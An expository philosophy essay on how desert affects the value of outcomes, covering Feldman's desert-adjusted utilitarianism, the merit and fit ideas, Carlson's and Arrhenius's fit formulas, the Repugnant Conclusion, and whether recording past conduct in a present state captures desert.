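# Desert in the value of outcomes, and whether recording past conduct in the state captures it

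## Desert and the value of an outcome

In moral philosophy, desert is what a person is worthy of receiving because of some fact about them, whether or not any rule grants it. A student who does outstanding work in a course deserves a high grade, and a criminal who has hurt many innocent people deserves a harsh penalty. Philosophers have long used the idea in theories of justice and punishment. Some also use it in theories of value, claiming that an outcome is better, other things being equal, when the people in it get what they deserve.

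If the value of an outcome depends on what people deserve, then judging it usually requires looking at the past, because what people deserve usually depends on what they did earlier. A decision-maker who considers only the present state seems unable to do this. The obvious solution is to include people's past conduct in the description of the present state. Whether this works depends on what desert is and exactly how it affects value.

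### A person, a thing deserved and a base

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* gives a formula for desert claims: S deserves M in virtue of B. S is the person, M is the treatment or condition they deserve, and B is the fact about them that makes them deserving. Philosophers call B the desert base. If Hans deserves praise for his efforts, Hans is S, praise is M and his efforts are B. People often leave out a part in conversation, but they should be able to supply it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* (2002), someone who calls a colleague deserving but cannot explain what she deserves or why is misusing the concept.

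What someone deserves can be pleasant, unpleasant or neither. Mediocre work, for example, deserves a mediocre grade, which is neither a benefit nor a burden. Likewise, one person may deserve to be happy, another to be unhappy, and a third to have a neutral level of welfare, meaning how good a person's life is for that person. The amount of welfare someone deserves can therefore be positive, negative or zero.

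The 2002 entry includes the provider of the thing deserved in M, so the formula doesn't need a fourth part. Hans, for example, deserves praise from his teacher, not from a passing stranger. This also leaves room for cases with no provider. After a long run of undeserved misfortune, a person may deserve some good luck, though nobody in particular owes it to them. Such cases matter for theories of value, since it can be good that their luck improves even where nobody had a duty to improve it.

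The base must be a fact about the person who deserves. The fact that 3 is a prime number makes nobody deserving. But not every fact about a person can be a base. If punishing a certain innocent man would have good consequences, that is a fact about him, but it does not make him deserve punishment. Philosophers disagree over which further conditions a base must meet, for instance whether the person must be responsible for it. Effort and wrongdoing are among the least controversial bases, and they are enough to begin setting out the theories of value.

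Several bases for desert usually apply to one person at once, and they can conflict. A terrorist may work extremely hard at his plan, and effort normally counts toward deserving success, but the aim of the plan counts far more heavily against it. A student may lose nights of sleep over a term paper that turns out to be terrible. One approach is to treat each base as counting toward some desert, and to reach a verdict only after weighing them all. Nobody has a principled method for this weighing, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's earlier entry calls it "pretty mysterious".

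Theories of value mostly set this problem aside. They take as given a single number for each person, the desert level d, which is how much welfare that person deserves all things considered. In real cases, people would argue a good deal about d. The receipt, p, is how much welfare the person actually gets. The theories are about how the value of an outcome depends on d and p.

### Deserving something and having a right to it under the rules

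Entitlement, like desert, relates a person, a treatment and a base, but it comes from a rule that an institution has in force. If a company's rules grant two weeks of paid leave after a year of full-time work, an employee who has worked the year is entitled to the leave on that basis alone.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* distinguishes desert from entitlement with an example. A wealthy grandfather has two grandchildren. One is rich and vicious and never treated him with respect, while the other is poor and virtuous and always cared for him. The grandfather leaves his whole fortune to the vicious one. The law of inheritance is unambiguous, so the vicious grandchild is entitled to the money, but he does not deserve it. The virtuous grandchild may well deserve some of the money but is not entitled to any.

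A person can also deserve something that no rule grants them. An athlete trains for years, at real sacrifice, and the organisers cancel the competition at the last minute. No rule entitles her to a chance to compete, but it is natural to think she deserved one. Similarly, a racing driver leads all the way and crashes on debris just before the finish. The prize goes to whoever crosses the line first, but many people would still think the driver who crashed deserved it.

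Some philosophers have tried to reduce desert to entitlement, so that deserving something means having a claim to it under some set of rules. If the rules are the ones actually in force, the proposal fails, because a slave society's rule that strong and healthy slaves must work in the fields without pay would imply that those slaves deserve this. Using ideal rules instead also leads to problems. If the ideal rules are those that produce the most welfare, and some seriously unfair rules happen to do that, then people deserve the burdens those rules would impose. If the ideal rules are those that give people what they deserve, the account is circular.

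A more resilient version ties desert to justice. On Samuel Scheffler's reading, John Rawls thought that people deserve whatever the principles of justice assign to them and nothing else. This avoids the slavery case, because slavery is unjust. But desert can then no longer help explain why one distribution is more just than another. The theories of value discussed here need desert for that sort of explanation, so they treat it as independent of rules.

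The will is a document that exists now, and an executor can read it to find out who gets the fortune. But the executor could know the will by heart without knowing how each grandchild treated the old man over the years.

### The objection from justice

An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than others. Most axiologies deal in intrinsic value, the value something has in itself, apart from what it leads to. Happiness is a plausible example, whereas money is useful for what it buys. Consequentialist moral theories use an axiology to settle how to act. In the standard form of consequentialism, an act is permissible if and only if no alternative open to the agent would have led to a better outcome.

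The simplest axiology adds up welfare. If the people in an outcome have welfare levels p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the value of the outcome is

V = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ.

Together with consequentialism, this gives total utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that maximizes total welfare.

Suppose Smith and Jones each deserve 25 units of welfare. In one outcome, each receives 25. In another, Smith receives 50 and Jones receives nothing. The sum is 50 in both, so a total utilitarian considers the two outcomes equally good. In *Desert as Fit*, Arrhenius adds that if moving to the unequal split would increase the total even slightly, total utilitarians would have a duty to make the move. If Smith would receive 51 units and Jones none, for example, they would have to take away Jones's 25. Rawls made famous the general complaint that a sum of welfare depends on how much there is but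 not on who has it.

Smith and Jones are equally deserving, so somebody who cared only about equality would also prefer 25 and 25. Desert and equality support different splits when people deserve different amounts. If Smith deserved 50 and Jones deserved nothing, the lopsided split, not the even one, would give them both exactly what they deserve.

Feldman (1997), in *Adjusting utility for justice*, has a starker example in which the two sides are far from equally deserving. The Haves have always enjoyed a great deal of pleasure from goods they stole from the Have Nots, to whom they are also cruel. The Have Nots have struggled all their lives without pleasure, and they remain decent even to the people who robbed them. Someone must now give extra goods to one group or the other, and Feldman stipulates that the resulting amount of pleasure will be the same either way. Total utilitarianism then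 implies that there is no reason to prefer the Have Nots, which is hard to believe.

The stipulation is meant to block a familiar utilitarian answer, that rewarding good conduct encourages more of it, so utilitarians will in practice favour the deserving. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick described an interpretation of desert along these lines, on which saying that someone deserves a reward for a service means that rewarding them is expedient, because it induces them and others to do the same again. This surely explains part of why societies reward people, but it fails as an account of desert, because what is expedient can differ from what is deserved. Suppose a very popular man has done something terrible and nobody believes he did it. Punishing him would cause widespread anger and might do more harm than good, but he still deserves it. The philosopher E. F. Carritt described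 the reverse case, in which the authorities cannot catch any of the people committing a cruel crime and hang an innocent man as a deterrent. The man did not deserve to be hanged, even if hanging him deterred others.

Another response is to change the axiology and keep the rest of consequentialism. Skow (2011), in *How to adjust utility for desert*, aims to make the value of a possible world depend on both how well-off and how deserving its people are. Nayır (2024) gives a one-person example in which Jack receives 1,000 units of well-being in each of two worlds that are alike except that he deserves them in only one. Summing welfare gives both worlds the same value, but an axiology that includes desert can rank the world where Jack deserves his well-being higher. Feldman proposes adjusting the value of each person's pleasure or pain by what that person deserves.

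The case for changing the axiology rests mostly on judgments about examples. In *Deservingness Transfers*, Skarsaune attacks views of this kind but grants that most people would prefer a world where the virtuous prosper and the wicked suffer to the reverse. That is a guess, though a safe one, and it leaves open whether the preference is about the value of outcomes. One could keep valuing outcomes by the sum of welfare and hold that people have a separate duty to treat others as they deserve, which sometimes competes with the duty to do good. W. D. Ross's theory of plural duties has room for this. Some opponents of consequentialism go further and doubt that it makes sense to speak of the value of a whole world. A desert-adjusted axiology attracts consequentialists because it would let them keep the single principle that we should bring about the best outcome and still get cases like the Haves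 and the Have Nots right.

Of the things people deserve, these axiologies usually count only welfare. Suppose a neighbour accidentally tears up a woman's plants and owes her an apology, but she cares about neither the plants nor the neighbour. The apology would not make her life better, so on the usual assumption it would not make the world better either, even though she deserves it. Some defend the assumption by holding that only moral desert, the kind that goes with being a good or bad person, affects the value of a world. Others seem to adopt it for convenience.

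### Worlds, states and the past

A possible world, as Skow and other philosophers use the term, is a complete way that things might go, including everything that happened before the moment of choice. A state, as people who study decision-making use the word, is a description of the world at one moment. (Philosophers also speak of "states of affairs", which can be of any size and cover any stretch of time. A possible world is a very large state of affairs, but not a state in this narrower sense.) A history is the whole sequence of states and actions up to a given moment, so it covers more than a state but less than a possible world.

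Total utilitarians also evaluate whole worlds, so in principle they count past welfare. But past welfare never affects a choice, because all the options open to an agent at a given moment share the same past, which adds the same amount to each option's total. In Feldman's example, the Haves' years of enjoyment and the Have Nots' years of misery are in the total whichever group gets the goods. A total utilitarian deciding what to do needs to ask only how much pleasure each option will produce from now on, and can use the past as evidence about that.

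If the axiology includes desert, the past no longer cancels out when we compare the options. The theft and the cruelty are still common to both, but they affect how much the new pleasure is worth, depending on who receives it. The same goods, producing the same pleasure, add a different amount of value if they go to the thieves than if they go to the people the thieves robbed. So the ranking of the options can depend on facts that are entirely in the past.

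Most desert theorists hold that what a person deserves depends only on past and present facts about them. Franzen's *Desert and Equality* (2025) defends a version of this view, on which people deserve goods because they have done good. A few theorists allow that someone can deserve something now because of what they will do later. Even if they are right, that later conduct lies outside the present moment, so a description of that moment alone could leave it out.

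### Ann and Ben

The Haves and the Have Nots differ in too many ways for a clean test of desert. A decision-maker who knew nothing of the past might favour the Have Nots simply because they are poor. A smaller case avoids this problem.

Ann and Ben have spent the past year on the same job. Ann did her work, while Ben cheated by passing off other people's work as his own. The job is over, and a decision-maker now has ten units of welfare to divide between them. We stipulate that, for this division only, Ann deserves 8 units and Ben deserves 2 because of what each of them did, so there is exactly enough to give both what they deserve. Their present situations are otherwise the same. They are equally healthy and well-off, have the same needs, and would benefit equally from each unit.

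In a second version of the past, the roles are swapped. Ann cheated and Ben worked, so Ann deserves 2 units and Ben deserves 8. The present is the same in both versions.

In real life a year of cheating leaves traces, such as emails and the memories of colleagues, and a detailed enough description of the present would include some of them. The case excludes these traces by stipulation. The decision-maker's description of the present covers health, wealth, needs and prospects, and it is the same on both versions of the past. A decision-maker who goes by that description alone must therefore rank the possible divisions in the same order on both versions. But someone who cares about desert wants the larger share to go to whichever of Ann and Ben did the work.

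## Feldman's adjustment of pleasure and pain by desert

Feldman starts from hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and pain the only thing bad in itself. Hedonists usually value an episode of pleasure by its intensity and duration, regardless of whose pleasure it is. Feldman makes the value of an episode depend on both how much pleasure or pain the person receives in it and how much they deserve in it. He values a whole outcome by adding up the adjusted values of its episodes.

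Feldman calls this view justicism, and others call it desert-adjusted utilitarianism. In *Justice, Desert, and the Repugnant Conclusion* he derives it from some ideas of the philosopher Franz Brentano. He talks about pleasure and pain mainly because they make the theory easier to explain, and it would work equally well with other accounts of welfare. Vessel (2021), in *Desert-Adjusted Utilitarianism, People, and Animals*, applies the theory to choices that affect both people and animals.

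According to Arrhenius, Feldman takes the basic bearer of value to be a compound of a person's experience and that person's desert level, d. This is his reason for calling desert-adjusted value intrinsic. He holds that something intrinsically good must be good because of the way it is in itself, and a pleasure feels the same whether or not the person deserves it, so the pleasure alone could not account for the difference in value. On this view, the past affects value only through d, and two people with entirely different histories but the same d contribute the same value if they receive the same amount of pleasure or pain.

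### What affects a person's desert

Feldman lists several things that affect how much someone deserves, including whether they have already had too much or too little pleasure or pain, how morally worthy they are, what rights and legitimate claims they have, and how conscientiously they have worked.

Past receipt is the surprising basis for desert here, because it need not involve anything the person did. Feldman defends such bases with the case of restaurant patrons who fall ill after being served spoiled food. They deserve compensation, though they are in no way responsible for their illness. Arrhenius (2007), in *Meritarian Axiologies and Distributive Justice*, similarly assumes that a patient who catches a painful disease through no fault of her own can deserve an expensive treatment.

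Past welfare cancels out when a total utilitarian compares outcomes, but for Feldman it helps determine how much people's future welfare is worth. If Ann had spent the previous ten years in pain and Ben had spent them in comfort, Ann would deserve more than her 8 units, even if the year's work were the same.

Nothing so far determines how much welfare a person deserves. Arrhenius points out that no defender of a theory of this kind had shown how to get from a ranking of people by merit to the amount of welfare each deserves, or had even discussed the problem. If we know that Ann worked and Ben cheated, we can tell that she deserves more than he does, but not that she deserves 8 units rather than 6. The figures in the Ann and Ben case are stipulated, as are those in Feldman's examples.

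### The six principles

Feldman describes the effect of desert with six principles, one for each combination of three kinds of desert with pleasure or pain. A person has positive desert if they deserve some pleasure, negative desert if they deserve some pain, and neutral desert if they deserve neither.

| Desert | Effect on the goodness of pleasure | Effect on the badness of pain |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | enhances it | enhances it |
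| Neutral | none | none |
| Negative | mitigates it | mitigates it |

One way to satisfy all six is to multiply the pleasure or pain a person receives by a positive number that depends on their desert. The multiplier is 1 for neutral desert, more than 1 for positive desert and less than 1 for negative desert, so a good person's pleasure and pain both count for more than a bad person's. Suppose it is 2 for a very good person and ½ for a very bad one. Ten units of pleasure then count for 20 if the good person gets them and 5 if the bad person does. Ten units of pain count for −20 and −5.

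The principles leave open how far mitigation can go. According to Arrhenius (2003), in *Feldman's Desert-Adjusted Utilitarianism and Population Ethics*, Feldman considers the possibility that it goes past zero, making deserved pain good. Feldman also suggests in one place that pleasure is worth nothing when the person enjoying it deserves pain, and in another that it is bad.

Thomas Hurka, who has his own theory of desert, objects to letting values change sign in this way. If deserved pain is simply good, the right response to a deserved punishment is simple pleasure, but Hurka thinks we should be both satisfied that justice is being done and pained by the suffering. Arrhenius doesn't find this decisive, because our attitudes can respond to what is good or bad for a person as well as for the world. A justicist can therefore regret what the punishment does to the criminal and still think the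 world better for it.

### The Haves, the Have Nots and the surgeon

In the case of the Haves and the Have Nots, past receipt, moral worthiness and rightful claims all favour the Have Nots. If the new goods would produce 100 units of pleasure for either group, then with the multipliers above they are worth 200 if they go to the Have Nots and 50 if they go to the Haves. Feldman says the Have Nots will also be disappointed if they lose out again. Their disappointment is a pain felt by people with positive desert, so it counts for more than its actual amount.

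According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Feldman thinks his theory can also handle the Organ Transplant, a standard objection to utilitarianism. Five patients will die unless each gets a different organ, and a surgeon could save them all by killing a healthy visitor and giving them his organs. If nobody would ever find out, total utilitarianism seems to require the killing. Feldman's list of factors that affect desert includes rights and legitimate claims, which suggests a way to avoid this conclusion. The visitor has a claim to his own organs and the patients do not, so his future welfare could count for more than theirs.

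It would have to count for a lot more. Suppose each of the six would enjoy another 100 units by surviving. If all six are equally deserving, the same multiplier applies to everyone and five lives still outweigh one. Sparing the visitor comes out better only if his multiplier is more than five times the patients'. That is hard to defend when the patients have done nothing wrong, and if his organs could somehow save fifty people, the multiplier would have to be more than fifty times theirs. So the principles permit the answer Feldman wants, but whether they deliver it depends on numbers that they don't supply. (A different objection, in *The Right, the Good and the Problem of Distinct Identities*, is that Feldman's axiology gives justice absolute priority and so collapses into a deontological theory, one that puts justice before good results.)

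### Merit and fit

Feldman doesn't always follow his principles when he assigns numerical values to lives. By his figures, a person who deserves 1 unit and gets 1 contributes 2 to the value of the world, and a person who deserves 100 and gets 100 contributes 200. A person who deserves 100 and gets only 1 contributes −49, and one who deserves 100 and gets nothing contributes −50. He explains that "receipt of much less good than you deserve is not good for the world".

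The figure of −49 contradicts the principle that positive desert enhances the goodness of pleasure. Let V(p, d) be the value contributed by a person who receives p and deserves d. Arrhenius states the principle as follows:

If p > 0 and d₁ > d₂ ≥ 0, then V(p, d₁) > V(p, d₂).

On this principle, if two people receive the same positive amount, the more deserving one contributes more value. So if both receive 1 unit, but one deserves 100 and the other deserves 1, V(1, 100) must be greater than V(1, 1). Feldman's numbers make V(1, 1) equal to 2 and V(1, 100) equal to −49. He has called his choice of numbers "somewhat arbitrary", but the conflict remains with any numbers that make the life of the person who gets less than they deserve negative in value and the life of the person who gets the 1 unit they deserve positive.

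The −50 is also hard to reconcile with adding up episodes. A person who feels neither pleasure nor pain has no episodes to adjust, so the sum for their life should be 0. To reach −50, Feldman has to count the absence of deserved pleasure as bad in itself.

Persson (1997), in *Ambiguities in Feldman's Desert-adjusted Values*, explains these conflicts by separating two ideas that Feldman does not distinguish. On the merit idea, welfare is worth more when its recipient is more deserving. On the fit idea, value depends on how closely what people receive matches what they deserve. Feldman's six principles express the merit idea, but his value of −49 makes sense only on the fit idea, because 1 is far from 100.

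The same conflict arises over punishment. Suppose a petty thief deserves 5 units of pain and receives 500. By Feldman's principle for negative desert, those 500 units are less bad than the same pain would be for someone who deserves neither pleasure nor pain. But Feldman also writes that it is not so good for someone who deserves pain to get either more or less than they deserve, since a punishment should be proportional to the crime. On this fit idea, most of the thief's pain is not mitigated. Arrhenius therefore suggests limiting the principle to deserved pain.

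Arrhenius reports that Feldman agreed in correspondence that his two principles about neutral desert were confused, and accepted a restatement of them. Later readers have often taken him to have held all along that value depends on the fit between the well-being a person receives and the well-being they deserve. *Explaining the Geometry of Desert*, for example, describes him as defending this claim.

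Persson considers the merit idea, the fit idea and a combination of them, and thinks none would save the theory. One of his reasons is that justice involves comparing people with one another, which all three ignore. Whether this objection succeeds depends on whether desert is comparative, which philosophers dispute. But the merit idea has problems even if desert isn't comparative.

### Multiplying receipt by desert

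The simplest version of the merit idea uses the desert level itself as the multiplier:

V(p, d) = p × d.

If Smith deserves 10 units, Jones deserves 20, and each has nothing, then giving 10 units to Smith is worth 10 × 10 = 100 and giving them to Jones is worth 10 × 20 = 200. This seems reasonable because Jones is more deserving.

The formula does worse in the case of Ann and Ben. If each gets what they deserve, the total is 8 × 8 + 2 × 2 = 68. If Ann gets all ten units, the total is 10 × 8 = 80. In general, if Ann gets x units and Ben gets the rest, the total is 8x + 2(10 − x), or 20 + 6x, so each unit moved from Ben to Ann adds 6. If instead Ben worked and Ann cheated, Ben gets everything. The formula therefore responds to the past in the right direction, but it leaves the less deserving person with nothing when there was enough to give both exactly what they deserved.

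It can also favour someone who already has far too much. In an example from the Stanford entry, Smith again deserves 10 and Jones deserves 20, but Smith's life will be worth 0 and Jones's will be worth 100. A benefactor can add 10 units to either life.

| Choice | Smith's contribution | Jones's contribution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 × 10 = 0 | 100 × 20 = 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Help Smith | 10 × 10 = 100 | 100 × 20 = 2,000 | 2,100 |
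| Help Jones | 0 × 10 = 0 | 110 × 20 = 2,200 | 2,200 |

The formula ranks helping Jones, who already has five times what he deserves, above bringing Smith up to exactly what he deserves. The ranking would be the same for the next 10 units and the 10 after that.

Some of the formula's defects come from using d itself as the multiplier. The formula multiplies the pleasure of someone with neutral desert by 0, making it worthless, whereas Feldman's principles leave such pleasure at its ordinary value. If someone deserves 5 units of pain, it makes 100 units of pain worth −100 × −5 = 500, and 1,000 units worth 5,000, so harsher torture makes the outcome better. Positive multipliers of the kind described earlier avoid both results. They don't help Smith, because Jones's multiplier is still higher than his and applies to every unit Jones receives, however many he already has.

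In *Taking Justice Too Seriously*, a critical discussion of Feldman's theory, Vallentyne (1995) distinguishes absolute desert, which is how much a person deserves in total, from marginal desert, which is roughly how strongly they deserve one more unit given what they already have. Multiplying receipt by desert assumes that a person's marginal desert stays constant and is proportional to their absolute desert. Vallentyne holds that without this assumption, we still need some connection between the two. He proposes a weaker condition, that someone with greater absolute desert must have at least as much marginal desert at every level of receipt, and more at some level.

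This condition allows marginal desert to fall as a person receives more. Suppose Ann's first unit is worth 8, her second 7, and so on down to 1 for her eighth, with later units worth nothing, while Ben's first unit is worth 2, his second 1, and later ones nothing. The best division of ten units gives Ann 8 and Ben 2, for a total of 36 + 3 = 39, whereas giving all ten to Ann yields only 36. Likewise, another unit for Jones is worth nothing when he already has 100, so the benefactor should help Smith.

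This schedule still favors the more deserving person when there isn't enough to give both people what they deserve. With only six units to divide, it gives all six to Ann, because her sixth unit is worth 3 and Ben's first is worth only 2. Some people will think that correct, but others will say that Ben has the stronger claim to the last unit because he would otherwise get none of what he deserves. Vallentyne's condition doesn't decide between these views, since it also allows schedules that would give Ben some of the six.

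### The Repugnant Conclusion

Feldman also hoped that adjusting for desert would solve a problem about population size. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit asked how many people there should ever be, and found that the obvious utilitarian answer leads to what he called the Repugnant Conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* gives his formulation. For any population of at least ten billion people who all live very well, we can imagine a much larger population that would be better, if nothing else differs, even though its members have lives barely worth living.

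The Repugnant Conclusion follows from adding up welfare. If ten billion people have 100 units each, the total is 1 trillion. If 2 trillion people have 1 unit each, the total is 2 trillion, so the second world counts as better. In his introduction to the 1997 reprint of his paper on the problem, Feldman calls the assumption behind this totalism, the view that the value of a world is the sum of the values received by the people in it. Many philosophers think the conclusion shows that totalism is false, but Feldman keeps totalism and changes what goes into the sum.

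Suppose everyone in both worlds deserves 100 units. By Feldman's figures, each of the ten billion people in the smaller world contributes 200, for a total of 2 trillion. Each person in the crowded world receives 1 unit and contributes −49, for a total of −98 trillion. Adding more such people makes the crowded world worse, so it can never be better than the smaller one.

This argument needs the fit idea. On the merit idea, a deserving person's single unit of pleasure is worth more than 1, so the pleasures of enough such people would total more than 2 trillion. Yet the example of the Haves and the Have Nots seemed to need only the merit idea. Arrhenius makes the same point about the whole theory, that Feldman relies on the merit idea in discussing distributive justice and on the fit idea in discussing populations.

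Arrhenius doubts that the fit idea rescues the theory even here, because the rescue depends on assuming that people in the crowded world deserve 100 units. Feldman himself considers a world of a billion billion people who each deserve 1 unit and get it, and concludes that its value is two billion billion. That is a million times the value of the world in which ten billion people deserve and get 100. So on this theory, some imaginable population of people with lives barely worth living is better than the flourishing ten billion, which is the Repugnant Conclusion.

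A defender could reply that a world where everyone gets exactly what they deserve is not so repugnant, but everyone in the flourishing world also gets exactly what they deserve, and their lives are a hundred times better. A stronger reply is that nobody could deserve as little as 1 unit of pleasure, perhaps because everyone deserves a good life just by being a person. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of Feldman's theory, which allows desert to fall below zero. If some people are bad enough to deserve pain, others could presumably be just bad enough to deserve only 1 unit of pleasure.

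Feldman's view also has trouble if everyone does deserve 100. By his figures, a person's contribution rises from −50 when they receive nothing to 200 when they receive everything they deserve. If it rises continuously, as Arrhenius thinks Feldman assumes, it must be 0 at some point in between. People who receive slightly more than that break-even amount contribute slightly more than 0, and enough of them will outweigh the ten billion. Their lives would be better than barely worth living, but Feldman's figures don't determine how much better, because they don't fix the break-even amount.

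Below the break-even point, adding a happy person makes the world worse. A person who deserves 100 units of pleasure and gets 1 has a life worth living but contributes −49. A person who deserves 1 unit of pain and gets it contributes something better than −1, because negative desert mitigates the badness of pain. On Feldman's theory, it is therefore better to add someone who suffers than someone whose life is mildly pleasant, provided that the sufferer deserves the pain and the happy person deserves much more pleasure. Arrhenius (2000), in *Future Generations*, tests the theory against his Non-Sadism Condition, which is meant to rule out preferring to add people who suffer rather than people whose lives are worth living.

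A justicist might accept this result and argue that the world is worse when very good people get almost nothing. Failing one such condition is also not unusual, since *Future Generations* contains a proof that no theory of the value of populations can satisfy all the conditions Arrhenius finds compelling. Still, Arrhenius concludes that justicism is not convincing as an account of how many people there should be. He is more hopeful about the fit idea as an account of how to divide welfare among a fixed group of people.

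## Scoring how well receipt fits desert

The simplest way to measure how well a person's receipt fits their desert is by the gap between the two, |p − d|, which is the size of the difference whichever number is larger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy builds its simplest fit formula by subtracting this gap from the person's welfare:

V(p, d) = p − |p − d|.

The value of an outcome is again the sum of everyone's contributions. If Ann deserves 8 units and Ben deserves 2, four ways of dividing the 10 units score as follows.

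| Ann gets | Ben gets | Ann's contribution | Ben's contribution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 8 − 0 = 8 | 2 − 0 = 2 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 − 2 = 8 | 0 − 2 = −2 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 − 3 = 2 | 5 − 3 = 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 − 6 = −4 | 8 − 6 = 2 | −2 |

The best division gives each person exactly what they deserve, whereas multiplying receipt by desert gave Ann everything. If Ben worked and Ann cheated, 2 for Ann and 8 for Ben scores 10 instead. The formula also gets the benefactor's choice right, since helping Smith scores 30, while helping Jones and doing nothing each score 10.

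But the formula gives no value to welfare above what a person deserves. Once p is larger than d, each extra unit of welfare adds 1 but also widens the gap by 1, so the contribution stays at d. Raising Jones from 100 to 110 adds nothing, even if it makes nobody worse off. Someone who deserves 5 units of pain contributes −5 if he suffers them and −5 if he goes free, so the formula gives no reason to punish him either.

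Below the desert level, each extra unit adds 2 to the score, however little the person has. Suppose two people deserve 10 units each and there are 10 units to divide. A person who gets p units contributes 2p − 10, so the total is 0 whether they get 5 each or one gets everything. Similarly, if there are six units for Ann and Ben, every split that gives neither of them more than they deserve scores 2.

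### Two requirements

Erik Carlson proposed two requirements for a theory of this kind in *Consequentialism, Distribution and Desert* (1997). First, when the amount available equals the total that people deserve, giving each person exactly what they deserve must be better than any other division. Second, when everyone deserves the same, dividing a fixed amount equally must be better than dividing it unequally. Carlson's reason for the first requirement is that a theory without it sometimes permits giving one person too much and another too little when this doesn't increase total welfare.

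The simplest fit formula satisfies the first requirement. Total welfare is the same in every division, so the best division is the one with the smallest gaps between receipt and desert, and there are no gaps when everyone gets exactly what they deserve. The formula fails the second requirement, as the tie between two people who deserve 10 each shows.

Feldman's theory fails both of Carlson's requirements. Suppose two people deserve neither pleasure nor pain. In the first outcome they feel neither, and in the second, one feels 10 units of pleasure and the other feels 10 units of pain. By Feldman's principles, pleasure and pain keep their ordinary value when a person deserves neither, so both outcomes score 0. Both requirements imply that the first outcome is better.

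Restating those principles, as Feldman agreed to do, would not be enough, because his figures for positive desert also cause trouble. Suppose two people who each deserve 100 units have 100 units to share. If one gets everything, the total value by Feldman's figures is 200 − 50 = 150. Carlson reads Feldman's graph as giving 50 units a value of about 60, which makes equal division worth only 120. Vallentyne reads the value as 75, which makes the two divisions equally good. Equal division is better only if the value is above 75, which means that the first 50 units a person gets must be worth more than the next 50.

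Vallentyne's own suggestion that marginal desert falls as a person receives more would have this effect. Carlson points out that it still doesn't satisfy the requirements, because Vallentyne keeps Feldman's principles about neutral desert. Vallentyne doesn't endorse the resulting theory, and would rather leave justice out of the theory of value and protect it with rights.

### Carlson's formula

Carlson also proposes a formula of his own. In the notation used here, it has one part for people who get at least what they deserve and another for people who get less:

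V(p, d) = d + (p − d)ᵏ if p ≥ d, where k is between 0 and 1;

V(p, d) = d − (d − p)ᵐ if p < d, where m is greater than 1.

Because k is between 0 and 1, each extra unit of welfare above the desert level adds value, but less than the one before. Because m is greater than 1, large shortfalls count disproportionately. Suppose m is 2, and two people each deserve 10 but have only 10 units to share. If they get 5 each, each contributes 10 − 25 = −15, for a total of −30. If they get 6 and 4, the total is −32, and if one gets everything, it is −80. So equal division is best, which satisfies the second requirement.

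The formula has a technical flaw, which Carlson acknowledges. Raising 1 to any power gives 1, so giving one person a unit too much raises the score by exactly as much as giving another a unit too little lowers it. If two people deserve 10 each and there are 20 units, giving them 11 and 9 ties with giving them 10 each. Carlson suggests replacing a gap of 1 with a slightly larger number, such as 1.1. He also assumes that all the levels are whole numbers, because gaps smaller than 1 would make the problem worse. If k is ½ and m is 2, giving the two people 10.5 and 9.5 scores about 20.46, which is more than the 20 from giving them 10 each.

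Persson's more serious worry, in a note to *Ambiguities in Feldman's Desert-adjusted Values*, is that no value of m gives good results. If m is 2, people can get much of what they deserve and still contribute nothing positive. For example, a person who deserves 10 and gets 6 contributes −6. If m is close to 1, this problem mostly goes away, but equal division then has very little advantage. Giving 10 units to one of two equally deserving people and nothing to the other would be about as good as giving them 4.5 each.

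Arrhenius objects that the formula ignores how large a shortfall is relative to what the person deserves. Suppose one person deserves 2 units and has 1, while another deserves 100 and has 99, and we can give one more unit to either of them. By Carlson's formula, the unit adds 1 in both cases, whatever m is. Arrhenius thinks it should go to the person who has only half of what she deserves. The gains are also equal when both shortfalls are 2 units. If m is 2, a person who deserves 2 and has nothing contributes −2, and a person who deserves 100 and has 98 contributes 96. An extra unit adds 3 in either case.

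Someone could defend the formula by holding that a missing unit is equally unjust whoever lacks it. Arrhenius sees the appeal of this idea, which fits the thought that perfect justice has the same value whatever people deserve, but he rejects it because of examples like this one. The example with shortfalls of 2 seems harder to accept than his own because one of the two people has nothing at all.

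### Adding a term for fit

Arrhenius proposes that a life contributes its welfare plus a separate term for fit:

V(p, d) = p + F(p, d).

He sets two conditions on F but does not give a formula for it. The first is that, for any given desert level, F is higher the smaller the gap between receipt and desert, and gaps of the same size above and below count equally. If a person deserves 3, getting 4 and getting 2 have the same fit value. Getting 4 is still better overall, because the welfare term is 2 units higher. Other theorists would drop the symmetry because they think that, from the standpoint of desert itself, getting one unit too much is better than getting one unit too little.

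The second condition is that an improvement in fit counts for more the further the person is from what they deserve. If a person deserves 10, raising them from 3 to 4 increases F by more than raising them from 4 to 5.

The first condition is enough to satisfy Carlson's first requirement. When a fixed amount of welfare is divided, the p terms have the same total for every division, so only the fit terms matter. Each person's fit term is highest when they get exactly what they deserve. The condition also favours some transfers. Suppose two people each deserve 0, and one is at 100 while the other is at −100. Moving them to 90 and −90 is an improvement, because it brings both closer to what they deserve and leaves total welfare unchanged.

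Carlson's second requirement needs both conditions. Suppose two people have the same desert level d. We can give each of them q units, or give one of them q + e and the other q − e. Total welfare is the same either way. Equal division is therefore better if raising a person from q − e to q improves their fit by more than raising a person from q to q + e does. Arrhenius proves this by dividing the possible values of d into three ranges:

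- If d is closer to q + e than to q, both raises bring the person closer to what they deserve. The raise from q − e starts further away, so by the second condition it improves fit by more.
- If d is closer to q − e than to q, the same reasoning works in reverse. Lowering a person from q + e to q improves fit by more than lowering a person from q to q − e, which amounts to the same inequality.
- If d is anywhere in between, q is at least as close to d as the other two amounts are, and closer than at least one of them. By the first condition, two people at q have better fit in total than one at q + e and one at q − e.

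For example, let F be minus the square of the gap, and suppose that both people deserve 10. Raising one of them from 2 to 5 improves F from −64 to −25, a gain of 39. Raising one from 5 to 8 improves it from −25 to −4, a gain of only 21. So giving them 5 each is better than giving them 8 and 2.

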